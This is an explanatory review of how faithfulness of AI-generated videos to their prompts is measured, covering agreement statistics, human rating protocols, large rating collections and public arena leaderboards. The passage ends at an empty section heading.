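# Does a generated video show what its prompt asked for? Human raters, automatic metrics and the gap between them

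## What it means for a video to match its prompt, and how agreement between judges is measured

A text-to-video model is an AI system that turns a written description, the prompt, into a short video clip. Most current models use diffusion, which Kumar, Bhandari and Maragatham (2025) describe in *Bridging Text and Video Generation*. In training, developers add noise to real footage and the network learns to predict that noise so that it can remove it. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, while a numerical encoding of the prompt guides each step. Video is harder to generate than still images because objects have to persist from frame to frame, move, and change state. Current models do much of this well. In *MSBench*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran 14 systems, including Seedance 2.0 from ByteDance, Veo 3.1 from Google and Kling 3.0 from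 Kuaishou. Nine of the 14 produce 15 seconds of video in a single generation, and the newest can cut between several shots on instruction.

Content faithfulness, which most of the literature calls text-video alignment, is the degree to which a video shows what its prompt asked for. A video can look convincing and still not match its prompt. Measuring faithfulness requires a clear idea of what the prompt asks for and a way to tell whether two judges, human or automatic, agree on how well the video matches it.

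### The parts of a prompt

This invented two-sentence prompt contains at least six kinds of requirement: "A man in a red apron stands to the left of a girl at a kitchen table with three eggs on it. He cracks one egg into a bowl, then she stirs it with a fork, then he switches off the lamp."

| Part | In this prompt | What a judge has to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | man, girl, apron, table, eggs, bowl, fork, lamp | a still frame |
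| Attributes | the apron is red | a still frame |
| Counts | two people, three eggs | a still frame from before the first egg breaks |
| Spatial relations | man to the left of the girl, eggs on the table | a still frame |
| Actions | he cracks, she stirs, he switches off | a stretch of video |
| Sequence | egg, fork, lamp | the whole clip |

A judge can check the colour of the apron from a single frame. One frame is also enough to count the eggs, provided it comes from before the man cracks one and leaves only two whole. But a judge cannot tell from any single frame whether the girl is stirring, because a fork standing in a bowl looks the same whether or not it is moving. The order of events is harder still to check, because every frame may look correct in a clip where the lamp goes off first. The judge must also check who does what, since a clip in which the girl cracks the egg and the man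 stirs contains every object and action in the prompt but does not match it.

*FETV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies this split between space and time to 619 test prompts, sorting the attributes that a prompt tries to control into spatial ones (quantity, colour, camera view) and temporal ones (speed, direction of motion, order of events). Some automatic evaluators now make the same distinction. The evaluator proposed in *FVScore* (Do, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses selected still frames to check that an object is present or to count it, and segments of video to check motion. In the paper's example of a timing error, a guard has to tap a badge to enter a corridor, but the door opens slightly before the tap. Evaluators that judge the clip as a whole tend to detect that the guard gets in but miss that the door opened too early.

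Researchers do not agree on which parts of a prompt to check. TV-Align, the set of test questions in *VTok* (2026), covers counting, direction, relative position, relative size, colour, state and motion, but not the order of events. *SLVMEval* (2026), a test for evaluation systems, has a category for order but none for counting, although its "comprehensiveness" category, which covers whether the video shows everything in the prompt, might include a missing object. Two scores with the same name may therefore be based on different questions.

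Even with an agreed list, people differ on how many criteria to draw from a given prompt. *VideoArgus* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared checklists for 48 text-to-video prompts. Human-written checklists averaged 4.6 criteria per prompt, and those written by a language model averaged 10.6. The criteria could also cover visual quality and physical plausibility, so these averages don't count content requirements alone, but the gap is large enough to affect scores. A clip with one error loses about a fifth of its marks on a five-item checklist and a tenth on a ten-item one.

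### Faithfulness, looks and physics

Suppose one generator responds to the egg prompt with a steady, well-lit video of an old woman kneading bread, her hands rendered perfectly. Another produces a flickering clip with smeared faces, in which a man in a red apron stands to the left of a girl, cracks one of three eggs, waits while she stirs, and turns off the lamp. The first video has better visual quality, but it shows almost nothing the prompt asked for, so the second is far more faithful.

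Physical plausibility is separate from both picture quality and agreement with the prompt. A clip in which an egg passes through the rim of a bowl can be sharp and contain everything in the prompt, but it is still physically implausible. *A Survey of AI-Generated Video Evaluation* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) groups realism and obedience to physical laws with picture quality under alignment with human perception, and treats alignment with human instructions as a separate criterion. Do and colleagues classify requirements by their source. Text-video alignment covers only what the prompt states explicitly, while physical commonsense, consistency over time and the match between sound and picture cover what viewers expect of the events on screen, whatever the prompt.

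When raters scored four generators for the FETV benchmark, the one with the best-looking individual frames came third on alignment with the prompt. If researchers ask raters only "which video is better?", the answers will mix visual quality with alignment, and there is no way to separate them afterwards.

Some cases are borderline. If the egg is whole in one frame and open in the next, with no blow in between, a judge could call it bad physics or say that the man never cracked it. Do and colleagues class the early-opening door as a breach of an implicit requirement, yet "tap a badge to enter" nearly states the order outright. A faithful clip can presumably add details that the prompt doesn't mention, such as the colour of the walls or a cat on the windowsill, up to some point that nobody has fixed. Each study has to settle such cases in its instructions to raters, and two studies may settle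 them differently.

### People and automatic metrics

The direct way to measure faithfulness is to ask people. Researchers collect prompts, run each one through several generators and show the clips to raters. A rater may grade one clip at a time on a scale. For FETV, three graduate students graded each clip from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the grades. In a pairwise comparison, the rater instead sees two clips made from the same prompt and says which follows it better. Raters then don't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, but their answers show only which clip is better, not whether either is good. Both methods are slow. The FETV study needed 28,116 ratings for its 619 prompts.

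An automatic metric is a program that takes the prompt and the clip and returns a score. Some metrics compare numerical representations of the text and the frames, while others use software to caption the clip or detect objects in it. Others put questions about the frames to a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text) or ask it to grade the clip, and some are models that developers have trained on human ratings. Metrics are attractive because they are inexpensive to run. For example, the evaluator that Zeng and colleagues built needs about two minutes per clip on one data-centre chip. But a score is useful only to the extent that it matches what people would have said, and validation studies check this by having people and a metric judge the same clips. The rest of this section is about the numbers that these studies report.

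### Rank correlation

A metric may give a video 0.31 where people gave it 4.6 out of 5, so the raw scores are hard to compare. A rank correlation instead measures how closely the metric and the people agree on the order of the videos, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order).

For Spearman's rho, rank the videos by each judge, take the difference d between the two ranks of each video, and compute

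ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of videos. Here are five invented clips of the egg prompt.

| Clip | Human average | Human rank | Metric score | Metric rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 1 | 0.31 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.0 | 3 | 0.22 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 2.4 | 4 | 0.27 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 1.5 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

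Kendall's tau compares how people and the metric order each pair of clips. It is the number of pairs they order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. The five clips in the table make ten pairs. People and the metric differ on A against B and on C against D and match on the other eight, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Tau is usually smaller than rho on the same data, so a tau of 0.6 in one paper does not necessarily mean weaker agreement than a rho of 0.7 in another.

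Tau and rho also penalise errors differently. If a metric orders the clips B, C, A, D, E, it again gets two pairs wrong and tau stays at 0.6. But rho falls to 0.7, because clip A has dropped two places and the formula squares the drop.

Ties complicate this. Raters who have only five grades to give will often give the same one twice, and the short formula for rho is then wrong. The usual remedy is to give tied clips the average of the ranks they occupy and to compute an ordinary Pearson correlation on the ranks. (Pearson's coefficient, which many studies report alongside, measures how close two sets of numbers come to lying on a straight line, so it is sensitive to the size of the scores as well as their order.)

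### Pairwise accuracy and the chance level

When people have compared clips in pairs, the natural measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the clip that people chose. In the table it is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

Pairwise accuracy has to be judged against the 50% that random guessing would reach. Without ties, accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, so an accuracy of 60% corresponds to a τ of only 0.2.

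The chance level changes if raters may also answer "tie". *CoVEBench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, counts a metric as agreeing with a human tie only when its two scores are close together. It sets the threshold so that the metric has as many near-ties as people have ties. Suppose people call 20% of pairs a tie. A metric whose scores are unrelated to their choices would match half of the other 80% and a fifth of the ties, or 44% of all pairs. Other studies drop the tied pairs, which restores the 50% chance level but leaves only the pairs that people found easier to judge. Accuracies from studies with different rules for ties are therefore not directly comparable.

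### Agreement between raters

People also disagree with one another, sometimes through carelessness and sometimes because the prompt is ambiguous. For example, "to the left of a girl" might mean the viewer's left or the girl's own. The share of cases on which raters agree is a poor guide to their reliability by itself, because raters who guessed would also agree some of the time.

Fleiss's kappa corrects for this. It divides the raters' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If any two raters agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 20/50, or 0.4. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

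Kappa's correction for chance agreement lowers the score most when one answer is very common. Suppose the question is whether the apron is red, and raters answer yes for 90% of clips. Two people who answered yes at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time, so raters who agree on 88% of clips get a kappa of only about 0.33. This will happen more often as generators improve and most simple requests succeed.

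Fleiss's kappa works for any fixed number of raters per clip, who need not be the same people each time. Krippendorff's alpha, which the FETV study reports, is similar but can also account for how far apart two grades are. The verbal labels for kappa ("fair" for 0.21 to 0.40, "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80) are a convention from the 1970s with little justification. Kappa also tends to be higher when raters have fewer answers to choose from.

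Rater agreement affects how to interpret a metric's accuracy. If two careful people agree on only 70% of pairs, a metric that matches a single rater on 70% does about as well as a second person would. Matching the average of many raters is a different test, because averaging partly cancels their individual errors.

### Single videos and whole generators

The same scores can yield very different correlations depending on what the researcher averages first. Let hᵢ be the list of human scores for the clips that different generators made from prompt i, and mᵢ the metric's scores for those clips. Let H and M be the lists of each generator's average score over all N prompts, from people and from the metric. Then

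video-level agreement = (1/N) Σ ρ(hᵢ, mᵢ)

model-level agreement = ρ(H, M).

Video-level agreement is how closely a metric's ranking of individual clips, such as several attempts at the egg prompt, matches people's ranking. Pairwise accuracy on clips from the same prompt also measures this. Model-level agreement, the kind that matters for a leaderboard, is how closely the metric's ranking of whole generators matches people's. *AVBench* (2026), a benchmark for video with sound, reports both, as a model-level correlation and an accuracy on pairs from the same prompt.

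A metric can be unreliable at comparing individual clips but still rank generators reliably. Suppose people prefer generator X to generator Y on 70% of prompts, and the metric agrees with people on 60% of pairs, with its errors falling at random. The metric will then score X higher on 54% of prompts (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). That is only slightly better than chance for any one prompt, but over 1,000 prompts the metric will put X ahead overall more than 99% of the time. This holds only if the errors are random. If the metric gives higher scores to sharper pictures and Y's pictures are sharper, adding prompts will only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

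Many studies instead pool all clips from all prompts and generators into a single correlation. Zeng and colleagues prefer the within-prompt correlation, with six generators per prompt, because pooling mixes in differences between prompts. If every generator does well on "a dog runs" and badly on the egg prompt, a metric that gave higher scores to short prompts could still have a fairly high pooled correlation, even if it couldn't distinguish between any two clips of the same prompt. Differences between generators can have a similar effect. *TIQA* (2026), a study of images that contain written words, compared people's scores for the whole image with their scores for the lettering. The rank correlation was about 0.78 over all images and 0.98 over the averages of the ten generators.

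Model-level figures also tend to rest on very few data points. Five generators can be ranked in 120 possible orders, and 8 of these have a rho of 0.8 or more with the human order, so a metric that ranked the generators at random would reach 0.8 about once in fifteen tries.

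## Controlled studies with human raters

Rank correlations, accuracies and kappas all use human judgments as the reference. The reliability of that reference depends on how researchers collect the judgments, and their methods vary widely.

### How a rating study runs

Researchers need enough prompts to tell a real preference from chance. If raters prefer one generator on 55 of 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no difference between the generators. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 89 papers on video generation and found that many had people judge fewer than 100 samples per generator.

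Each generator then makes a clip from every prompt. Removing clips before the raters see them changes what the study measures. For the user study in *WorldWeave* (2026), the researchers picked 20 scenes using automatic metrics and their own visual screening, and state that the averages describe this curated set. A study that picked its clips this way could not then test how well the same metrics agree with human raters.

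Raters should not know which generator made which clip, since they may favour a name they recognise. Zhang and colleagues warn that raters from research labs may also favour whatever is newest. In *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026), a study of programs that rewrite a user's prompt before generation, 60 trained experts compared pairs of items without seeing which system was behind either one. Left and right positions were random in every comparison. Raters judged each criterion separately and could pick a winner or answer "both good" or "both bad", which is more informative than a plain tie.

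Inattentive raters are the other concern. *Event-Driven Video Generation* (2026) recruited 120 raters and had five of them judge each comparison, with separate questions about faithfulness to the text, quality and dynamics. One assignment in ten was an attention check, with a video that did not belong to the prompt. The study excluded raters who failed more than 20% of these checks or contradicted themselves on two or more repeated items.

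Researchers then combine the votes, usually by averaging grades and taking the majority on yes/no questions, but some throw disputed cases away. Two people labelled the test clips for *EmoTrace-Bench* (2026), a test of how well generated videos express emotion, and the researchers excluded every label the two disagreed on from the first reference. Excluding disputed labels is defensible when nobody can say who was right, but, like dropping tied pairs, it keeps only the easier cases.

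### Grades and comparisons

As the number of generators grows, pairwise comparisons need far more judgments than a rating scale, because n generators form n(n − 1)/2 pairs for each prompt. Five generators need 5 grades or 10 comparisons per prompt, and fourteen need 14 grades or 91 comparisons. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) used both methods on videos of computer-generated gestures and suggests that comparing every pair becomes unwieldy at about four systems. The two methods also took different amounts of time, possibly because raters could watch both clips at once when comparing but not when grading.

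A simple model from *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) helps explain the difference in noise. The model gives each clip a true quality q. A rater who compares two clips perceives q₁ − q₂ plus random error. A rater who judges one clip alone perceives q₁ − q₀ plus a different random error, where q₀ is the quality that rater considers good enough. If raters hold different standards, single-clip judgments scatter more, but comparisons don't because the standard cancels out. The paper reports that one model can fit both kinds of data as long as it allows a different precision for each.

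Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons over grades, citing earlier work that grades are noisier, but did not test both methods on the same videos. Published agreement figures don't settle which method is noisier either. For *VideoScore2* (2025), 15 trained people graded clips from 1 to 5, and Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 in two trials of 30 videos. In *MiVE* (2026), a paper on video editing, about 30 people also graded from 1 to 5 and reached 0.58. Zhang's trained raters, who compared pairs, reached only 0.24 on text alignment.

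Alpha depends on the clips as well as the raters, so a threefold difference in alpha doesn't mean that grading is three times as reliable. Alpha compares the raters' disagreement with the total variation in their answers, so it rises when the clips range from terrible to excellent and falls when they are all alike. Two clips from similar generators may be nearly equal, and people will then disagree whatever the method. Raters for *VideoScore2* also got feedback from reviewers during the trial rounds, which tends to make grades more alike. The paper's other measure, the share of clips on which all grades fall within one point of each other, was between 80% and 97%, but two people picking grades at random would reach 52%.

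### What 89 papers did

Zhang and colleagues report that 44 of the 89 papers in their survey used only automatic metrics. Of the rest, nearly 70% asked raters to compare clips, and 17 papers used a three-point or five-point scale. Their paper-by-paper appendix, however, marks only 34 of its 90 entries (two papers appear twice) as having no human study. The 70% figure matches the remaining 56 entries, so the 44 may be a mistake.

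The more serious finding is that papers reported little about how they collected human ratings. Most researchers recruited raters from their own labs, and only eight of the papers that did so described any training. Only two papers in the survey measured whether raters agreed with one another. Nine gave details of the interface, and none shared its code. As a result, for nearly all the human results in those papers, readers cannot tell whether a second group of raters would have given the same answer.

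### The T2VHE protocol

Zhang and colleagues proposed a standard procedure called T2VHE (Text-to-Video Human Evaluation), in which raters compare two clips on six criteria: video quality, temporal quality, motion quality, text alignment, ethical robustness and overall preference. For text alignment, raters answer the question "Which video has a higher degree of alignment with the prompt?" They consider whether each clip has the types and quantities of objects in the text and whether its visual style matches.

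The alignment guidance leaves out actions, spatial relations and the order of events, and the motion criterion covers only whether movement is natural and sufficient. If the girl cracks the egg and the man stirs when the prompt asked for the reverse, the clip still has the right objects in the right numbers and a suitable style. The definition in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) also covers the type, scale and direction of motion, the setting, and camera movement.

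To test the effect of training, the team collected votes from three groups of raters, with five raters from each group voting on each pair of clips. The first group were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who received training and five cents a task. The second were lab recruits who saw only the definitions. The third were lab recruits who also studied written guidance and a worked example for each reference point. All three groups judged every pairing of five generators on 200 prompts, a total of 2,000 pairs. The text alignment scores were as follows.

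| Generator | Untrained lab raters | Trained lab raters | Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen2 | 1.57 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Latte | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| Pika | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| TF-T2V | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Videocrafter2 | 1.24 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Untrained raters ranked Videocrafter2 second, but both trained groups ranked it last. Agreement between the online workers and the lab recruits, measured by alpha, rose from 0.07 without training to 0.33 with it, compared with 0.37 among the online workers. Among the lab recruits, agreement on text alignment rose from 0.15 to 0.24 with training.

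So an untrained group can get the order of generators quite wrong, at least by the standard of trained people. But the two groups that agreed had studied the same guidance, and if the guidance leaves out who does what, both will ignore it. Six of the paper's authors were also annotators, so some of the lab raters presumably had inside knowledge of the protocol. Training made the group's ranking stable, but 0.24 is still low, so any one person's vote is not dependable.

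### Halving the number of comparisons

T2VHE also includes a procedure for skipping comparisons whose outcome is easy to guess. It works in stages:

1. A program computes seven automatic scores for each clip and adds them up. Only one of the seven depends on the prompt.
2. It sorts the prompts so that those whose clips have the most similar totals come first, and people judge the first 200 pairs.
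3. From these votes the program estimates a strength for each generator.
4. It offers the remaining pairs in batches of 80. When two generators' strengths are far apart, the program is likely to drop the pair.
5. It re-estimates the strengths as votes arrive and stops when the ranking has stayed the same five times running.

Raters judged 1,068 pairs each on average instead of 2,000, and the generators' order was the same on all six criteria. The saving came mostly from Gen2, which was far ahead of the others and was involved in about three quarters of the dropped pairs. The estimate of Gen2's own score is therefore less certain, though its first place is not in doubt. The program dropped very few pairs among the three closest generators. The saving would probably be smaller with today's generators, several of which may be close in quality.

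### From votes to scores: the Rao–Kupper model

The obvious way to turn comparisons into a ranking is to count wins. This is unfair if one generator has mostly met strong opponents, and a procedure that skips pairs makes such imbalances certain. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967. Each generator has a positive score p, and a single number θ, at least 1, governs how often raters call a tie:

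P(X wins) = p_X / (p_X + θ p_Y)

P(Y wins) = p_Y / (θ p_X + p_Y)

P(tie) = 1 − P(X wins) − P(Y wins).

When θ is 1, there are no ties, and the formulas reduce to the Bradley–Terry model, in which X wins with probability p_X / (p_X + p_Y). A larger θ makes ties more likely.

Suppose raters compare X and Y on 100 prompts, and X wins 60, Y wins 25 and 15 are ties. Only the ratio of the scores matters, so we can set p_Y = 1. Setting the first formula equal to 0.60 gives p_X = 1.5θ, and setting the second equal to 0.25 gives θ p_X = 3. Substituting the first result into the second gives θ² = 2, so θ is about 1.41 and p_X is about 2.12.

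Suppose a third generator, Z, is never compared with X but beats Y on 68 prompts, loses on 19 and ties on 13. With the same θ, its score is about 3. The model predicts that Z would beat X half the time, lose a third of the time and tie a sixth of the time. The raw win rates against Y, 68% for Z and 60% for X, would have ranked Z above X but not given these probabilities. With more generators the equations have no exact solution, so a program searches for the scores that make all the observed votes most probable.

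The model assumes that a single number captures how good a generator is. In Zhang's data, however, Latte beat Pika on text alignment in seven of the eight prompt categories but lost on animals, so the overall order depends on the mix of prompts. Also, five people's votes on the same pair are not five independent pieces of evidence. To estimate the uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues resampled each rater's votes separately. *Verify What Matters* (2026), a paper on long videos, reports average ratings without claiming statistical significance, because several people had rated the same clips.

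### Has reporting improved?

*Event-Driven Video Generation* includes attention checks, a plan to report Fleiss's kappa for each criterion, and a correction for testing several rivals at once. *MiVE* gives alpha separately for simple videos (0.63) and complex ones (0.51) and tests each difference. It reports that its method's lead over Kling O1, a commercial editor, on complex videos (3.75 against 3.61) was not significant. *Verify What Matters* reports a problem that few papers mention. In one of its two studies, 78 of 2,400 submitted ratings lay outside the permitted range, and the researchers excluded them.

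Other studies still collect few ratings. In the *WorldWeave* study, most clips had three. For *LoCoT2V-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for long videos, three people graded 5% of the clips, and the researchers used the averages to check their automatic scores. In October 2026, *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) still described rating protocols as widely inconsistent, but it relied on Zhang's survey, which stops in 2024. These examples show that some studies report carefully, but they don't show how common this has become.

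### Three collections of ratings

Larger collections give a better idea of what people's alignment scores look like. They include TVGE, from *Towards A Better Metric for Text-to-Video Generation* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024); AIGVE-60K, from *LOVE* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025); and T2VEval-Bench, from *Comprehensive Subjective and Objective Evaluation Method for Text-generated Video* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

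| Collection | Clips | Generators | Raters per clip | Who rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVGE | 2,543 | 5 | 10 | experienced raters, trained for the task |
| AIGVE-60K | 58,500 | 30 | 15 | postgraduates from the team's lab |
| T2VEval-Bench | 1,783 | 12, plus 48 clips from Sora | 7 to 9 | 73 people from one university, aged 18 to 28 |

In TVGE, clips averaged 2.59 out of 5 for alignment with the prompt and 2.77 for quality, which reflects the weak generators of the time. The rank correlation between the two grades was only 0.22, so how good a clip looked was a poor predictor of whether it followed the prompt.

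In AIGVE-60K, the rankings of 30 generators by quality and by alignment have a rank correlation of 0.94. This is compatible with Wu's seemingly opposite result, because Wu's figure compares individual clips and the AIGVE-60K figure compares averages over whole generators. Better-funded generators tend to be better on both measures, but a clip from any generator may look good and still miss the prompt. Even the averages have exceptions, such as Vidu 1.5, which came fifteenth on quality and fifth on alignment.

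Raters in AIGVE-60K also answered a yes/no question about the specific skill that each prompt tested. Pixverse, the most accurate generator, passed 91% of all prompts but only 6 of the 11 (55%) about the order of events. Eleven prompts are too few for a precise estimate, but poor results on order were common across generators. No generator's average alignment score on these prompts was above 52, while the leader scored 60 overall.

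Wang and colleagues calculated scores on that scale by subtracting each rater's average from the rater's grades, dividing by the rater's standard deviation to get a value z, and computing 100(z + 3)/6. This makes strict and generous raters comparable. But a score of 50 then means "average for these raters on these clips" and no longer corresponds to a description such as "mostly matches", so collections that use this method can't show whether video generators as a whole have improved.

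AIGVE-60K is so large that its raters had little time for each clip. Every rater judged all 58,500 clips in an average of 60 hours, which is less than four seconds per clip for two grades and a yes/no answer. That is enough time to see whether an apron is red, but hardly enough to watch a five-second clip to the end. The paper also describes three to four hours of work a day over a month and a half, which would allow about ten seconds per clip. By contrast, raters in *NarrLV* (2025), a benchmark for long videos that tell a story, needed three to six minutes per clip. AIGVE-60K's raters also saw every clip cropped to a square. Zhang and colleagues had warned that cropping can interfere with judgments of alignment, presumably because it may cut out something the prompt asked for.

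Raters in a controlled laboratory scored the videos in T2VEval-Bench on five criteria, including overall impression. They evidently distinguished technical quality from consistency with the prompt, since Typemovie ranked fourth on technical quality and last on consistency, while VideoCrafter ranked second to last on technical quality and sixth on consistency. When Qi and colleagues trained a small network to predict overall impression from the other four scores, its output was most sensitive to consistency with the prompt. Sora ranked first on every criterion, but its 48 clips were already public, and its developer had good reason to publish strong ones.

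### Why people disagree

Some prompts have more than one reasonable reading, and training raters does not fix that. Others are clear, but it is hard to check whether a video follows them. For *TempoControl* (2025), a method for controlling when an object appears, graduate students judged which of two clips had the better timing. Several said afterwards that differences of one or two seconds were hard to assess, and that knowing the intended moment would have helped. Lack of expertise does not explain their difficulty, since they were computer-vision researchers.

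Raters also disagree about partial matches. If a clip has the man, the girl, three eggs and the stirring but the lamp stays on, one rater may give it a 4 because nearly everything is there and another a 2 because the last event never happens. Wang and colleagues handled this by having raters give a grade, which allows partial credit, and for complex prompts also answer a yes/no question about each part. A single "no" fails the clip, so a clip can get a high grade and still fail. In *NarrLV*, raters received a structured breakdown of each prompt, but on some pairs three raters still gave three different answers.

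How a video looks can also affect how raters judge its content. The clearest recent evidence comes from still images. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that people who vote on AI-generated images rank those with more attractive faces higher. In the researchers' simulations, this bias can change a leaderboard, which matters for public voting sites. The bias was comparatively low in one dataset whose raters had to describe and grade each image before ranking, which the researchers suggest made people look more carefully. Those votes were about general preference, so they don't show how much looks affect ratings when the question is strictly about the prompt. The weak correlation in TVGE suggests that the effect can be modest.

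Raters also differ in how careful they are. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model that estimates each rater's reliability along with the quality of the items, so that hasty raters count for less. On human evaluations of generative models, it gave more consistent rankings than the standard model. But such a model has to infer reliability from how well a person's votes agree with everyone else's, so the only rater to notice that the lamp went off too early will look unreliable.

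### Are people the gold standard?

Zhang and colleagues call human evaluation more convincing than automatic scores "so far", and researchers who build metrics try to match it. This is reasonable for averages over enough raters. Thomas (2025), in *Generative Action Tell-Tales*, added raters one at a time for a few heavily rated clips and found that the spread of the scores settled after nine or ten people. The average can still be imprecise at that point. If grades have a standard deviation of 1 and ten people rate each clip, the standard error is about 0.32 for a clip's average and about 0.45 for the difference between two clips, so ten raters can't reliably separate clips that are half a grade apart.

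One person's ratings are much less reliable than the average of several people's. In the study of 14 generators by Huang and colleagues, five people rated each of 780 clips. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between clips, ranged from 0.68 to 0.97 depending on the item, and was lower for questions about appearance. If those figures refer to the average of five people, as the paper's wording implies, the standard formula gives a single rater a reliability of about 0.30 to 0.87, so most of the variation in one person's scores on the least reliable items would be noise.

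Averaging cancels random errors but not shared ones. If all ten raters miss that the lamp went off before the egg broke, their average will be precise but wrong. Removing outliers, a usual step in cleaning the data, can make this worse. Qi and colleagues removed any score more than two standard deviations from a clip's average. With seven raters, a score can be that far from the average only if the other six nearly coincide, so the rule removes lone dissenters, who on a question of fact are sometimes the only raters who watched closely.

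Human ratings are a better gold standard for some questions than for others. Whether a clip looks natural depends entirely on what people think, but the number of eggs on a table is a fact that raters can get wrong. Researchers can check raters on factual questions, for instance by deliberately damaging a video so that they know the right answer in advance.

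## Public votes and outside tests of released video generators

Visitors to a public video arena write the prompts and decide what makes one clip better than another, whereas in a controlled study researchers choose the prompts and write the questions. *GenAI Arena* (2024), an early example, took votes on both images and video. Arena (formerly LMArena), created by researchers from UC Berkeley, launched its video rankings in August 2025. By 1 December 2026 it had counted 983,988 votes on 51 text-to-video generators.

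According to the help page of Arena (2026), a visitor logs in, types a prompt and waits up to ten minutes for two clips, usually five to eight seconds long, from two generators that the site picks at random. The site hides the generators' names, and the visitor has to view both clips before voting for the preferred one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear straight after the vote, and only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking.

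### From votes to ratings

Arenas publish their results as Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one side will win. If generators A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If the ratings are equal, A's share of the votes is one half. If A is 100 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and A's share is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points corresponds to 76% of the votes, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

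In the original Elo system, the winner of each game gains K(1 − E) points, where E is its expected score, between 0 and 1, and K is a constant. The loser drops by the same amount. The simulations in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* used a K of 64 and started every generator at 1,500, so the first vote between two new generators moved each rating by 32 points. Ratings computed this way depend on the order in which votes arrive. Arena and its competitor Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, instead fit the Bradley–Terry model (the Rao–Kupper model without ties) to all votes at once. A generator with strength p in that model gets a rating of 400 log₁₀ p plus a constant that each site can choose freely.

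These are some of Arena's text-to-video ratings for 1 December 2026. The last column applies the formula above to the gap between the leader and each rival.

| Rank | Generator | Rating | Expected share of votes for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | 1,541 | – |
| 2 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (Google) | 1,514 | 54% |
| 4 | Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | 1,505 | 55% |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 1,480 | 59% |
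| 14 | Sora 2 Pro (OpenAI) | 1,368 | 73% |
| 15 | Veo 3.1 with audio (Google) | 1,364 | 73% |

Generators in neighbouring places often have ratings too close to rank them reliably. On 12 May 2026, Arena rated the third-placed generator 1,372, plus or minus 11, and estimated that its true rank was between third and eighth.

The ratings are also relative. In April 2026, *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that ByteDance's generator was first on Arena with 1,450 points. By December its rating had risen to 1,480, but it had fallen to seventh. A rating depends on the other generators in the pool and on the current prompts and voters, so it can't show whether clips match their prompts more closely than they did a year ago.

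Developers can also test unreleased versions on Arena under codenames and publish the one they like best. If a company tests ten nearly equal versions and picks the one with the highest rating, part of its lead will be luck. To address this, Arena marks such a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

### What voters judge

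Arena's *How It Works* page tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Those needs presumably include a video that shows what the prompt asked for, but voters decide how much weight to give that. ByteDance's report describes the resulting score as a mixture of visual quality, realistic motion, coherence over time and adherence to the prompt.

A generator that follows prompts better can still lose a public vote if voters also judge how the clips look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X follows the prompt better than Y on 60% of prompts, but Y's clip looks better on 60%. If voters choose the clip that follows the prompt better 30% of the time and the better-looking clip the rest of the time, X gets 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 46% of the votes. Y then leads by 28 rating points, about the gap between first and second place on Arena.

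Nobody has published the real weights for video. For still portraits, the simulations with attractive faces replayed people's choices between real and AI-generated photographs 10,000 times. More attractive faces got higher ratings, and attractiveness affected the ratings more than whether the photograph was real.

Sound can also affect a generator's ranking. Artificial Analysis ranks silent clips and clips with sound separately. In June 2026, its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 tied at 1,211 points. On the silent board, HappyHorse led by 1,357 to 1,273, which corresponds to 62% of votes. The xAI generator grok-imagine-video was fourth without sound and eleventh with it, although it was only 21 points behind third place on the board with sound. Some of these differences may reflect faithfulness to the prompt, since a prompt can ask for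 a spoken line or the crack of an eggshell. Arena, by contrast, may pair a clip that has sound with one that has none.

Clip length can affect faithfulness, because a generator limited to five seconds has less time to show three events in order. Voters may also miss the end of a clip. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* sets a standard length of ten seconds but lets people vote after each clip has played for eight seconds. If the lamp in the egg prompt should go off in the ninth second, someone who votes at eight seconds won't see whether it does.

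### Who writes the prompts, and who votes

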